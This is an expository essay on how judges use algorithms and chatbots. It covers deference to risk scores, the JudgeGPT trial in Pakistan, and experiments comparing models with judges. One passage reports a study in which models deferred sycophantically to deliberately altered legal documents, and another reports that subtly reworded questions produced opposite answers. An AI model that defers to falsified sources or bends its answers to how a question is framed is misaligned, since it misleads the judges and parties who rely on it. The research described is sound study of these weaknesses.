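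A judge who overrules the score might prefer to release more people rather than be mistaken about risk. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again had the algorithm released the 85% it rated safest. Judges received cases almost at random, which let the researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Judges' discretion raised such misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

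The remaining 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. They differed from the other judges in how they used information the algorithm lacked, though they overruled it about as often and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant, free before trial, had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Angelova and colleagues present these explanations as suggestive. Their estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to reliably identify the best ones, so a court could not use them to let the best judges overrule the score and make the rest follow it.

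The judge in Dane County did better than the formula, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse, partly because the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the formula's full recommendations, including how cautious they were. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge unaided required it in 25%. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed, which removed differences in caution from the comparison. A score can therefore rank people by risk better than judges do and still be paired with a cut-off that is too strict.

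The 62-judge study is good evidence that people reject sound advice, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review finds little sign of the opposite problem. In one laboratory experiment the review describes, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. After Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing, the tool's influence on judges declined over time. This evidence all concerns risk scores, which judges may find easier to dismiss than written legal advice.

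### Recommendations as protection from blame

A judge may follow a recommendation without believing it. Kentucky's bail judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money from defendants at low or moderate risk. The predictions stayed the same, so judges learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, before and after the change. She also accounted for the predictions having been ignored by some judges until the new policy required their use. The recommendation alone raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases just below the high-risk cut-off.

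Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed an official recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. Elections also seem to increase deference. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial barely changed.

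This motive probably matters less for a public chatbot, since a judge who blamed one for a bad ruling would invite more criticism. A tool that the court system provides and recommends could give judges more protection from blame. Judges might then follow it more often, even if they didn't think its answers were any better.

### Why a partial trial can mislead

How much recommendations influence judges may also depend on how often judges see them. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the one judge in the Dane County trial saw the recommendation in only about half the cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who often lacks the recommendation may get into the habit of ignoring it, but may build a routine around it once it appears in every case.

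In the simplest version of their model, when a judge's own view differs from the recommendation, the chance that he or she follows it anyway is:

chance of following = *b* + *a* × share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a recommendation

Here *b* is the judge's basic willingness to follow and *a* is how strongly exposure increases it. Suppose *b* = 0.1, *a* = 0.2, and the judge would disagree with the program in 30% of cases. In a trial that shows the recommendation in half the cases, the chance of following is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the measured influence is 30% × 0.2 = 6 percentage points. If the court then uses the program in every case, the chance rises to 0.3 and the influence to 9 points. The trial would have understated the effect of full adoption by a third, even with correct randomisation.

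A partial trial can also overstate the effect of full adoption. Raji and Liu show this with a model of a judge who can act on only so many warnings and follows fewer of them as they become more common. In another version, the judge loses trust after seeing the program make mistakes. They also replaced the one Dane County judge with two or three simulated judges and varied how many recommendations each saw. This changed the estimated effect on decisions about non-white women by up to a factor of ten but barely changed it for white men. Because these results come from a model and simulations, they show that the problem could be large, but not that real judges behave this way.

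Imai and colleagues tested whether showing a recommendation in one case affected decisions in others, and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test shuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with recommendations at about half, so it could not detect an effect of the share. A better trial would assign different shares to different judges, with some seeing recommendations in every case and some in none. Such a trial would need many judges, so it would be much harder to run than one in a single courtroom.

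### When the recommendation comes with reasons

Unlike a risk score, a chatbot can write an explanation for the outcome it recommends. This makes agreeing easier, because the judge can reuse the text. It also makes disagreeing harder, because the judge has to find what is wrong with the chatbot's argument, whereas overruling a score may take only one important fact that the score ignores. These differences suggest that chatbots could influence judges more than risk scores have.

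Reasons also give the judge something to weigh. A judge who reads a memo can notice that it applies the wrong time limit, but can't tell from a score of 5 out of 6 alone that the score is mistaken. A judge who reads the memo critically and agrees with it has been persuaded, as lawyers' arguments are supposed to persuade. However, the judge may take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy.

It is also harder to know when to trust a chatbot than a risk score. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a list of every factor behind the score, so they could tell which facts it left out, but a chatbot's memo does not list what the model overlooked. Researchers can check a risk score by counting how many people with that score later miss court. They have no similar check on whether a chatbot read a contract correctly unless an appeal court rules on the point.

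Judges can agree with a chatbot without being influenced by it, because its answer depends on how they phrase the question. A judge who leans towards the claimant may phrase the request in a way that produces an answer favouring the claimant. An experiment could avoid this problem by preparing one memo for each case in advance, including some with deliberate errors, and showing the memos to half the judges. Comparing the two groups' decisions would show how often judges followed right and wrong reasoning.

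### A chatbot for judges in Pakistan

The largest trial of a chatbot with working judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT with the country's judiciary. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4 models, now several generations old, and searched about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes before answering. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. Of these judges, 1,197 received the chatbot and training in how to use it, 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course.

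Court records cover districts, not individual judges, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with more and fewer judges in the group that received specific training. A district with median exposure to this training resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than one with none, an increase of 6.3% over the average. Judges did not report working longer hours. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly.

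The researchers also compared opinions that the same judges had written before and after the trial began. Among judges who had the chatbot, the later opinions contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated, and they seemed slightly better in quality. A GPT model judged the quality, and it may prefer writing that resembles its own. Two Pakistani lawyers checked some of its comparisons without knowing which opinion was which. Their combined verdict agreed with the model's 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73%). Most of the opinions came from coursework, so judges may have chosen which ones to submit.

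These results are encouraging on speed and quality, but they don't show whether the judges reasoned independently. Judges could resolve more cases either by adopting the chatbot's view or by using it to polish reasons they had already worked out. The fall in appeals is also ambiguous, because losing parties may have appealed less if the rulings were better or if clearer writing made the same rulings more convincing. To measure the chatbot's influence, the researchers would need to know what the judges would have decided without it.

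The chat logs are more direct evidence of deference, since they record what judges asked for. Most requests were for legal research and help with writing. Judges with specific training used the chatbot about four times as much as those with the general course, but their requests shifted towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions. Their training had warned them about invented citations and made them practise checking answers against sources. More use therefore need not mean more deference, because judges can learn to ask for help that leaves the decision with them.

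### Loss of skill

Chatbots could also weaken judges' and lawyers' ability to decide without them. The worry is greatest for junior lawyers, who learn to reason about cases partly by doing the research and first drafts that chatbots now do. A clerk who has never had to find weaknesses in an argument may not notice them in a chatbot's memo, and will have little choice but to defer. Courts rely on human review as a safeguard, but it helps only if the reviewer can see what the machine missed. In the 62-judge study, few experienced judges managed that even with a simple score.

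The Pakistani trial offers only limited evidence about this worry. Its judges had served an average of 11.5 years when they received the chatbot, so they had learned their craft without it. Better opinions written with the chatbot also do not show that a judge would write better ones without it. A direct test would train two groups of new clerks, one with a chatbot and one without, then have both work on the same case unaided. It would need to last long enough for skills to form or fade.

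Loss of skill could also hide growing influence. Raji and Liu note that a judge who sees a score in some cases may work out its pattern and apply it in the others. A lawyer who has learned to think like a chatbot would likewise agree with it more often when working alone. The measured gap between aided and unaided decisions would then shrink, so the chatbot's influence would seem to fall even as it grew. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the lawyer's unaided decisions from before and after the chatbot arrived, or compare them with those of lawyers who had never used it.

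## How language models decide legal cases in experiments

A judge who defers to a chatbot takes on its way of reasoning as well as its answer. Researchers have studied that reasoning by giving language models the same simulated cases that human judges had decided earlier. They mostly want to know how formalist the models are, meaning how far they decide by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to fairness, policy and the people in front of them, whatever reasons they publish.

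### A war crimes appeal

The experiments with judges came first. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) adapted the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding crimes against Muslim civilians by supporting the Bosnian Serb army, and its appeal chamber overturned the conviction. The parties disputed whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. US federal judges read the trial judgment, the statute, the agreed facts, both sides' briefs and one precedent, and had about an hour to uphold or reverse the conviction.

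The researchers varied two details. Some judges received a precedent that did not require specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the others received one that did. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the war and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Neither precedent was strictly binding, but courts normally give such decisions weight. The defendant's behaviour after the war should have had little bearing on his guilt.

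The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, while the defendant's character had a large one. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the law and never mentioned the defendant's character. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2023) gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

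Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. They ran it 100 times, 25 for each combination of defendant and precedent. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model to read along with everything else, so it used its own summaries of both. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, with percentages calculated from the differences and regression results in the paper.

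| Defendant | Precedent favours | 31 judges | 91 students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o treated the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants almost alike, while the judges upheld the convictions of 56% of the sympathetic defendants and 93% of the unsympathetic ones. When the precedent favoured reversing, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in 38 of 50 runs. When the precedent favoured upholding, its rate of upholding was 22 percentage points higher, compared with about 32 points higher for the students and about 21 points lower for the judges. Posner and Saran suspect that the model tends to uphold convictions because most real appeals fail and its training texts reflect that.

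The difference between the model and the judges was statistically significant in only one of the four combinations, where the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported upholding his conviction. The judges' 40% in that combination comes from about ten people. The judges' indifference to precedent is better established. *Judges in the Lab* reports a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, including France, India and the United States, in which the effect of precedent was barely detectable.

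Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When told that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's good deeds only to dismiss them. When asked how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in every version of the case. When told to reason as a legal realist about the sympathetic defendant, it upheld the conviction every time and defended the rule with policy arguments. Sympathy affected its answers only when they asked it to judge, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right, and the paper describes the direction of that effect inconsistently.

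A judge who asks a model for a draft that takes fairness into account may therefore not get one. Posner and Saran tested such instructions only on GPT-4o, and newer models may respond differently. They did repeat the basic experiment on six other models and at other settings of GPT-4o, and 12 of the 14 repetitions produced results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as did GPT-4.1 at one setting. Both were given the full documents, so GPT-4o's summaries may have left out some of the details that made Horvat likeable. But Gemini 3 Pro was also given the full documents and showed no such effect.

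### A car accident

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a dispute more ordinary for an American judge than a war crimes appeal. A woman is severely injured as a passenger in her friend's car, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

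Which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, a looser test under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers designed the materials so that this test pointed to the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case.

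In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the complete materials this time and ran it 25 times on each version, for 200 runs in all. The table combines the results for versions with different sympathetic parties.

| Court and accident | Law pointed to | Judges who followed it | GPT-5 runs that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule), accident in Nebraska | No cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
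| Wyoming (rule), accident in Kansas | Cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard), accident in Nebraska | Cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard), accident in Kansas | No cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Total | | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

Ten of the 13 judges given the rule (77%) followed the law, compared with 22 of the 48 given the standard (46%). So few judges received the rule that this difference could be due to chance. Klerman and Spamann found only weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

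Posner and Saran acknowledge that GPT-5's 200 runs are not equivalent to 200 judges, because each run is another sample from one model. Sympathy made no difference to its decisions, so it in effect solved four legal problems correctly, 50 times each. It still did much better than the judges, and this held when the researchers told it that it was in an experiment. To check whether the case was in GPT-5's training data, they also gave it the materials and found that it could not name the study they came from.

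Results for other models varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92%, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 did so in only 50%, slightly less often than the judges. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it applied the law of the parties' home state regardless of what the court's own law required. GPT-4o and GPT-5 have since been superseded, so the exact scores matter less than the trend in these tests towards stricter application of the law.

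### Better judges or only stricter ones

These results may mean that the models apply the law more faithfully than judges do, and the judges' written reasons in the car accident case support this reading. In the South Dakota versions, 26 judges chose the wrong state by the researchers' measure. Fourteen of them said that the two people lived in different states because they counted the driver's move after the accident, although the test depends on where people lived when it happened. This is a mistake in applying the rule rather than a wise decision to bend it. GPT-5 never made this mistake, but GPT-4o made it in 12 of its 21 wrong answers.

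The other reading is that judging includes knowing when to depart from a rule. Posner and Saran note that only 31% of the judges applied the cap, though the law required it for 46% of them. Judges may have found it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her damages. State courts have openly acted on similar views, and Kansas's supreme court struck down the cap in 2019. A judge who dislikes the cap may also be more willing to accept a mistaken reading of the law that avoids it. In South Dakota, 17 of 23 judges erred when the law required the cap, compared with 9 of 25 when it did not. The study was too small to rule out chance.

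It is also debatable whether all these judges were wrong. The South Dakota standard lists several connections to consider, including the place of the injury and the place of the conduct that caused it. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard permits only one outcome, and say the gap between judges and models may be smaller than it looks. Under the Wyoming rule alone, where the right answer is clearer, the judges' score rises to 77%, but that figure comes from only 13 judges.

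Posner thinks the models' resemblance to students counts against them. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture he gave in April 2026, reports that he asked the audience whether they would want law students to be judges. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because students may be worse judges for lack of experience with witnesses, settlements and running a trial, and still be better at setting aside a defendant's manners. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that this habit is a fault in the models.

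The justification for departing from the law also differs between the two experiments. South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgment, and a damages cap raises a real question of justice. Whether a general later joined a reconciliation commission has little to do with whether he aided war crimes, although Posner and Saran concede that a judge might take remorse as evidence of what he had intended. The judges in that case also did not mention his character. If a judge departs from a rule openly, the losing party can challenge the departure on appeal. The two judges who refused to apply the cap in Wyoming did so openly, by invoking a public policy exception. If a judge is moved by sympathy but writes only about precedent, the appeal court cannot review the influence of that sympathy.

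In the war crimes case, GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges, yet it often decided against the precedent it had been given. Posner and Saran think that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, in which judges always seem to follow the rules. They suggest letting AI resolve some low-stakes disputes that depend on applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results.

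### Messier cases

The experiments gave the models unusually simple tasks. Someone else had already found the facts and chosen the relevant authorities, and the models only had to pick one of two answers. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only realistic experiments with real judges are likely to tell us about real courts. Even in such experiments, the judges worked without clerks, colleagues or time to reflect, so their scores may understate how well they follow the law in practice.

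Models do much worse when they have to build the legal argument themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Their answers averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners, who included members of the chamber, found "cardinal errors" of legal logic, and one warned that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Writing these answers is closer to writing a judgment than choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law is.

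Following authority can be a weakness when the authority is false. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws repeal, correct or extend one another. They gave models the relevant documents, then altered details such as the date a law took effect or the territory it covered. The instructions allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading, but the models tended to rely on the altered documents over what they had learned in training, and larger models did so more. Most of the models were small by current standards, and the largest was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. The finding bears on the war crimes experiment because a model that follows whatever precedent it receives will also follow one that a lawyer has misquoted.

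### The same question asked twice

A judge usually asks a chatbot a question once and sees one answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models give the same answer when asked again. They prepared 500 questions from real cases, each with the facts, both sides' arguments and a request to say who should win. They put each question repeatedly to models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, with randomness set as low as possible. Every model sometimes named different winners for the same question. According to Posner and Saran, some did so on up to half the questions. These models are now old, but GPT-4o was also used in the war crimes study, where a later rerun with the same settings changed 24 of the 100 outcomes.

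A little arithmetic shows what instability means for the parties. If a model favours the claimant with probability *p* each time, two judges who ask it the same question will get different answers with probability:

chance of disagreement = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If a model favours the claimant 70% of the time when asked about the same case, two judges who each ask it once will get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Each judge sees a confident paragraph, with no sign that the case was close. A judge could discover this by asking twenty times and counting the answers. But close cases are the ones in which the parties are entitled to a judge's own view. Posner said he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case is close.

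GPT-5 gave the same answer every time in the car accident case. Newer models may be more consistent, or the case may have been easier than real court disputes. It is unclear which explanation is right, because no one tested both GPT-5 and the older models on both sets of questions.

Rewording a question can change a language model's answer. Most research on this concerns models that grade other texts, not legal disputes. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models on 880 items and compared how often each model gave the same answer when a request was repeated exactly and when it was reworded. Rewording reduced agreement on all four types of task, most of all when the model had to place something on an ordered scale (a drop of 0.181, against 0.057 for the next largest). If that carries over to law, it is a greater worry for sentencing and damages than for yes-or-no rulings.

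Careful wording may not solve the problem. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewordings of the instructions that were closer in meaning did not produce more consistent scores, and no single version worked best across tasks. Courts could reduce variation by giving every judge the same prompt, but they would have little reason to think that the prompt they chose gave the right answers.

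### Victims and prestige

The Posner and Saran studies tested whether a model favours a likeable party when the law supplies an answer. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) asked five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, for ratings and amounts that no legal rule determines. Liu gave them pairs of stories that differed in one detail and ran each story ten times. The human figures come from earlier studies that used different materials, so they are only a rough guide.

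One pair of scenarios tested the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has harmed them. In one version a classmate borrows a student's iPad and returns it, and in the other the classmate breaks it. People rated the student about half a point more moral on a nine-point scale when she was a victim. The models raised their ratings by 0.5 to 1.9 points. In court, this might make a model too likely to accept a complainant's account.

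Liu also tested whether models, like people, penalize a victim of sexual assault who had at first consented to intimacy. Only the two versions of ChatGPT 5 answered both of the stories needed for the comparison; the other models refused at least one. Neither version imposed a penalty, but both gave each victim 9.0, the highest possible score, so the scale may have been too short to show a difference.

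Prestige had a mixed effect. The models awarded employees between about 1.6 and 3 times as much when the employer accused of discrimination was a prestigious firm rather than an ordinary one, while the human benchmark was 3 times. Whether an expert witness was affiliated with Yale or Ohio State affected the models much less than it affected people. DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced a thief who was a doctor to about a year longer than a thief who was a receptionist, but the other models that answered showed small differences in both directions.

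The variation between runs is more alarming than the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the employment case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 3 to 9 out of 10. With ten runs per story, this variation also makes the smaller differences between averages unreliable. A judge who asked once could get either extreme and might then anchor on it.

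These results fit with the formalism in the other experiments. GPT-5 had to choose between two answers by applying a rule or a standard, whereas Liu's models were given a story and asked to fill in a number. Models may be most consistent where the law already constrains judges and least consistent where judges have the most discretion.

### Many courts, one model

Judges in different courts may soon consult the same program, as judges in Pakistan did with JudgeGPT, and a shared model could make courts more consistent. In the South Dakota version of the case, with the accident in Nebraska, six judges would have limited the injured woman to $250,000 and 17 would have given her $750,000, so her award would have depended on which judge she drew. If all 23 had followed GPT-5, every such plaintiff would have received the same amount.

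A shared model also repeats its mistakes in every court that uses it. If Wyoming's judges had all relied on GPT-4.1, they would have applied the wrong state's law in every version of the case, and comparing their rulings would have shown perfect agreement. An update to the model could then suddenly change the results of later cases without any change in the law.

Appeals would also catch fewer errors. Suppose that three appeal judges each get a question wrong 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. A majority will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases:

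3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If all three judges on a panel adopt the answer of a single model that is wrong 10% of the time, the panel will also be wrong 10% of the time and will lose the benefit of having several judges. That benefit is already smaller than it would be if judges made mistakes independently, because they share training and assumptions. An appeal court that consults the model the trial judge used will tend to approve the trial judge's error.

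Disagreement between courts can be useful as well as harmful. When two American appeal courts interpret a statute differently, later courts can compare their reasoning, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such conflicts. A model can prevent this disagreement from arising. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes models giving one unqualified answer to a contested question of meaning, and sometimes giving the opposite answer just as confidently when the question is worded differently. Judges who receive the same answer may never learn that there was a reasonable alternative.

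Using models from several companies may not restore the missing views. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The examiners and models largely agreed on ten answers. The examiners split on the other question, where some candidates had reached the right result without citing the decisive section of the code. The grading rules did not say how serious that omission was. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Twenty-two models scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the strict examiner's view, although the models came from different companies and varied greatly in size and price.

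The strict examiner may have been too harsh, and the split concerned a few answers to one exam question, so the study cannot show how models would divide on real disputes. It does show that 26 models can agree closely on a point that the rules leave open and qualified lawyers dispute. A court that counted the models as 26 separate opinions would overestimate how settled the law was. If each judge on an appeal panel wrote a provisional note before anyone consulted a model, any disagreement would be on record.

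## Asking a chatbot what a legal word means

A judge can also ask a chatbot what a word means, which is a much narrower question than who should win. Many disputes depend on a word that a statute or contract uses without defining it. Since 2024, Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, has asked chatbots what such words mean and published his questions and their answers.

### The ordinary-meaning rule

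American courts generally give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, the sense people give it in everyday life, unless the context calls for a technical one. The justification is that ordinary people have to understand and follow rules, so courts should read the words as they would. If a park bans vehicles, a court would ask whether people would call an ambulance a vehicle. Courts apply the rule to contracts and insurance policies as well as statutes, and they look for the meaning the words had when the legislature or the parties adopted them.

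Judges usually start with their own sense of the word and with dictionaries. Some also search a corpus, a large collection of text, and count how often writers use the word in each sense. But a judge can pick whichever dictionary sense is convenient, and the corpus counts depend on which texts the compilers chose. Surveys of the public measure ordinary understanding more directly, but few judges or lawyers have the time or money to run them. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which the law professor Kevin Tobia found that dictionaries, corpus searches and lay people's intuitions diverged.

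### A trampoline and a robbery

James Snell, whose landscaping work was insured, installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's yard, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. His insurer refused to cover a claim over a child's injury. The trial court consulted several dictionary definitions and held that the work was not landscaping. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld the result for a different reason. Snell had said in his insurance application that he did not build recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy.

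Newsom joined that opinion but wrote separately about the word "landscaping". He had spent hours on it, and dictionaries had not helped much. One limited landscaping to changing the plant cover, while another included reshaping the ground and adding ornamental features. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. It described altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and gave paths and fences as examples. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT said yes. Google's Bard said that this depended on how broadly one defined the word, and called it "a matter of opinion".

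The second case concerned a federal sentencing guideline that raises the offence level for robbery from 20 to 22 if anyone was "physically restrained". Joseph Deleon pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter and left with the money about a minute later. Nothing in the record shows that he touched the cashier. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the increase because its earlier decisions applied it whenever a robber left the victim no alternative but to comply.

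Newsom agreed that those decisions bound the court but thought them wrong. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, and defining each word separately works for some phrases but fails for others, such as "white noise". He therefore put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, ten times each. The 30 answers shared a core of bodily contact or a tangible device or barrier. This favoured Deleon's reading, although at least four of Claude's ten answers also counted blocking someone's path. The Eleventh Circuit (2025) has since repeated its broad reading in the case of another robber who said he had touched no one.

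The answers differed slightly from one run to the next, which worried Newsom at first. He later found it reassuring, because ordinary people would also phrase their answers differently around a shared core. That analogy is weak. Differences between runs of the same model come largely from a setting that adds randomness to its output, so thirty answers from three models don't show how a population uses a phrase the way a survey of thirty people would.

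### Common knowledge and a dog in a hot car

*Ross v. United States* (2025) is often mentioned alongside Newsom's opinions, but the D.C. Court of Appeals judges in that case used ChatGPT to test a fact rather than the meaning of a word. Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for over an hour on a 98-degree day with the windows open a few inches, and a trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. The majority reversed because prosecutors had not proved how hot the car was or that the dog was in distress, and common knowledge could not substitute for that proof.

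Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car in those conditions was harmful, and the answer was an unequivocal yes. He then asked about an earlier case, in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees, and the answer was that it depended on several factors. Deahl thought both answers matched common sense. He did not treat the chatbot as a measure of common knowledge, since it could also supply obscure facts, such as that the forty-first element is niobium. He argued only that a claim is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true.

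The majority replied with its own query about an earlier case, in which the court had held that jurors could not infer from the available evidence that a working 2002 Dodge Intrepid was worth more than $1,000. ChatGPT estimated that such a car would have been worth $3,000 to $5,000 in 2012, which seemed to contradict that ruling. Deahl then asked whether it could say "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the car was worth more than $1,000. ChatGPT answered that this was likely, but that certainty depended on mileage, condition and other factors. Both questions were fair, and each produced an answer that supported the side that asked it.

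The chatbots' answers did not determine the result in any of these three cases. Judge John Howard, who joined the *Ross* majority, wrote separately that his colleagues had used a tool to help them think and had not delegated the decision.

### Does a model learn ordinary usage?

Newsom mainly argues that models learn from ordinary people's language. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on more than 400 billion words, and the internet text used to train models ranges from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. He argues that a model that can predict this text must have captured how people use words in context, for example by distinguishing a bat in the attic from a baseball bat. He proposes using models alongside dictionaries, not in place of them.

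One objection concerns the text that chatbots are trained on. Newsom acknowledges that he is unsure exactly what the companies include, and that people with little internet access may be under-represented. He also notes that ChatGPT defined "toboggan" only as a sled, though the word can also mean a knitted cap, mainly in the American South and Midland. The age of the text matters too, because a court interpreting a 1964 statute needs the meaning the word had in 1964. Newsom hopes that engineers will find a way to limit a query to a particular period. *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), which reports early tests by McAdams and Engel, also examined whether GPT could recover meanings from the 1950s.

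A second objection is that a model asked for a definition may not draw on how people use the word. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, think the model more likely imitates what people write about words in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums. If so, Newsom's finding in *Deleon* that the chatbots agreed with the dictionary method is weak confirmation, since the chatbots may have been paraphrasing dictionaries.

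The further training, or tuning, that turns a text predictor into a chatbot can also change its judgements about meaning. Purushothama and colleagues asked models, before and after tuning, whether insurance policies covered 138 invented losses. Tuning cut the number of losses that Llama 8B classed as covered from 80 to none, but raised Gemma 7B's from 39 to 131. Both models are small, and companies tune commercial chatbots much more elaborately, so the size of the effect in those chatbots is unknown. But a chatbot's answer reflects its developer's choices as well as the public's language.

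### Easy to consult and open to inspection

Newsom's second argument is that chatbots are cheap and readily available to judges, lawyers and ordinary citizens. His questions about landscaping cost him nothing. This advantage is real, but it also makes it easy to keep asking until the chatbot gives the desired answer. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, warn of both accidental misuse and deliberate abuse. Purushothama and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, report that Waldon and Schneider's team obtained opposite answers by subtly changing the questions from *Snell* and *Deleon*.

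Newsom replies that judges can already pick the dictionary that suits them, and that chatbots are probably harder to manipulate if judges disclose their research. Disclosure would help, but a question to a chatbot can be worded in countless ways, while the number of dictionaries is limited and the losing side can consult the same ones.

His third argument is openness. Judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another, whereas Newsom printed his questions and the full answers. On this point, his opinions are better than ordinary practice. But readers may be unable to check the answers by asking again, because companies replace their models, whereas a printed dictionary stays the same. Google had already replaced Bard with Gemini by the time *Snell* came out, and newer versions have since succeeded all three models used in *Deleon*. If someone repeats Newsom's question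 today and gets a different answer, the cause could be the new version or chance.

### Models compared with ordinary people

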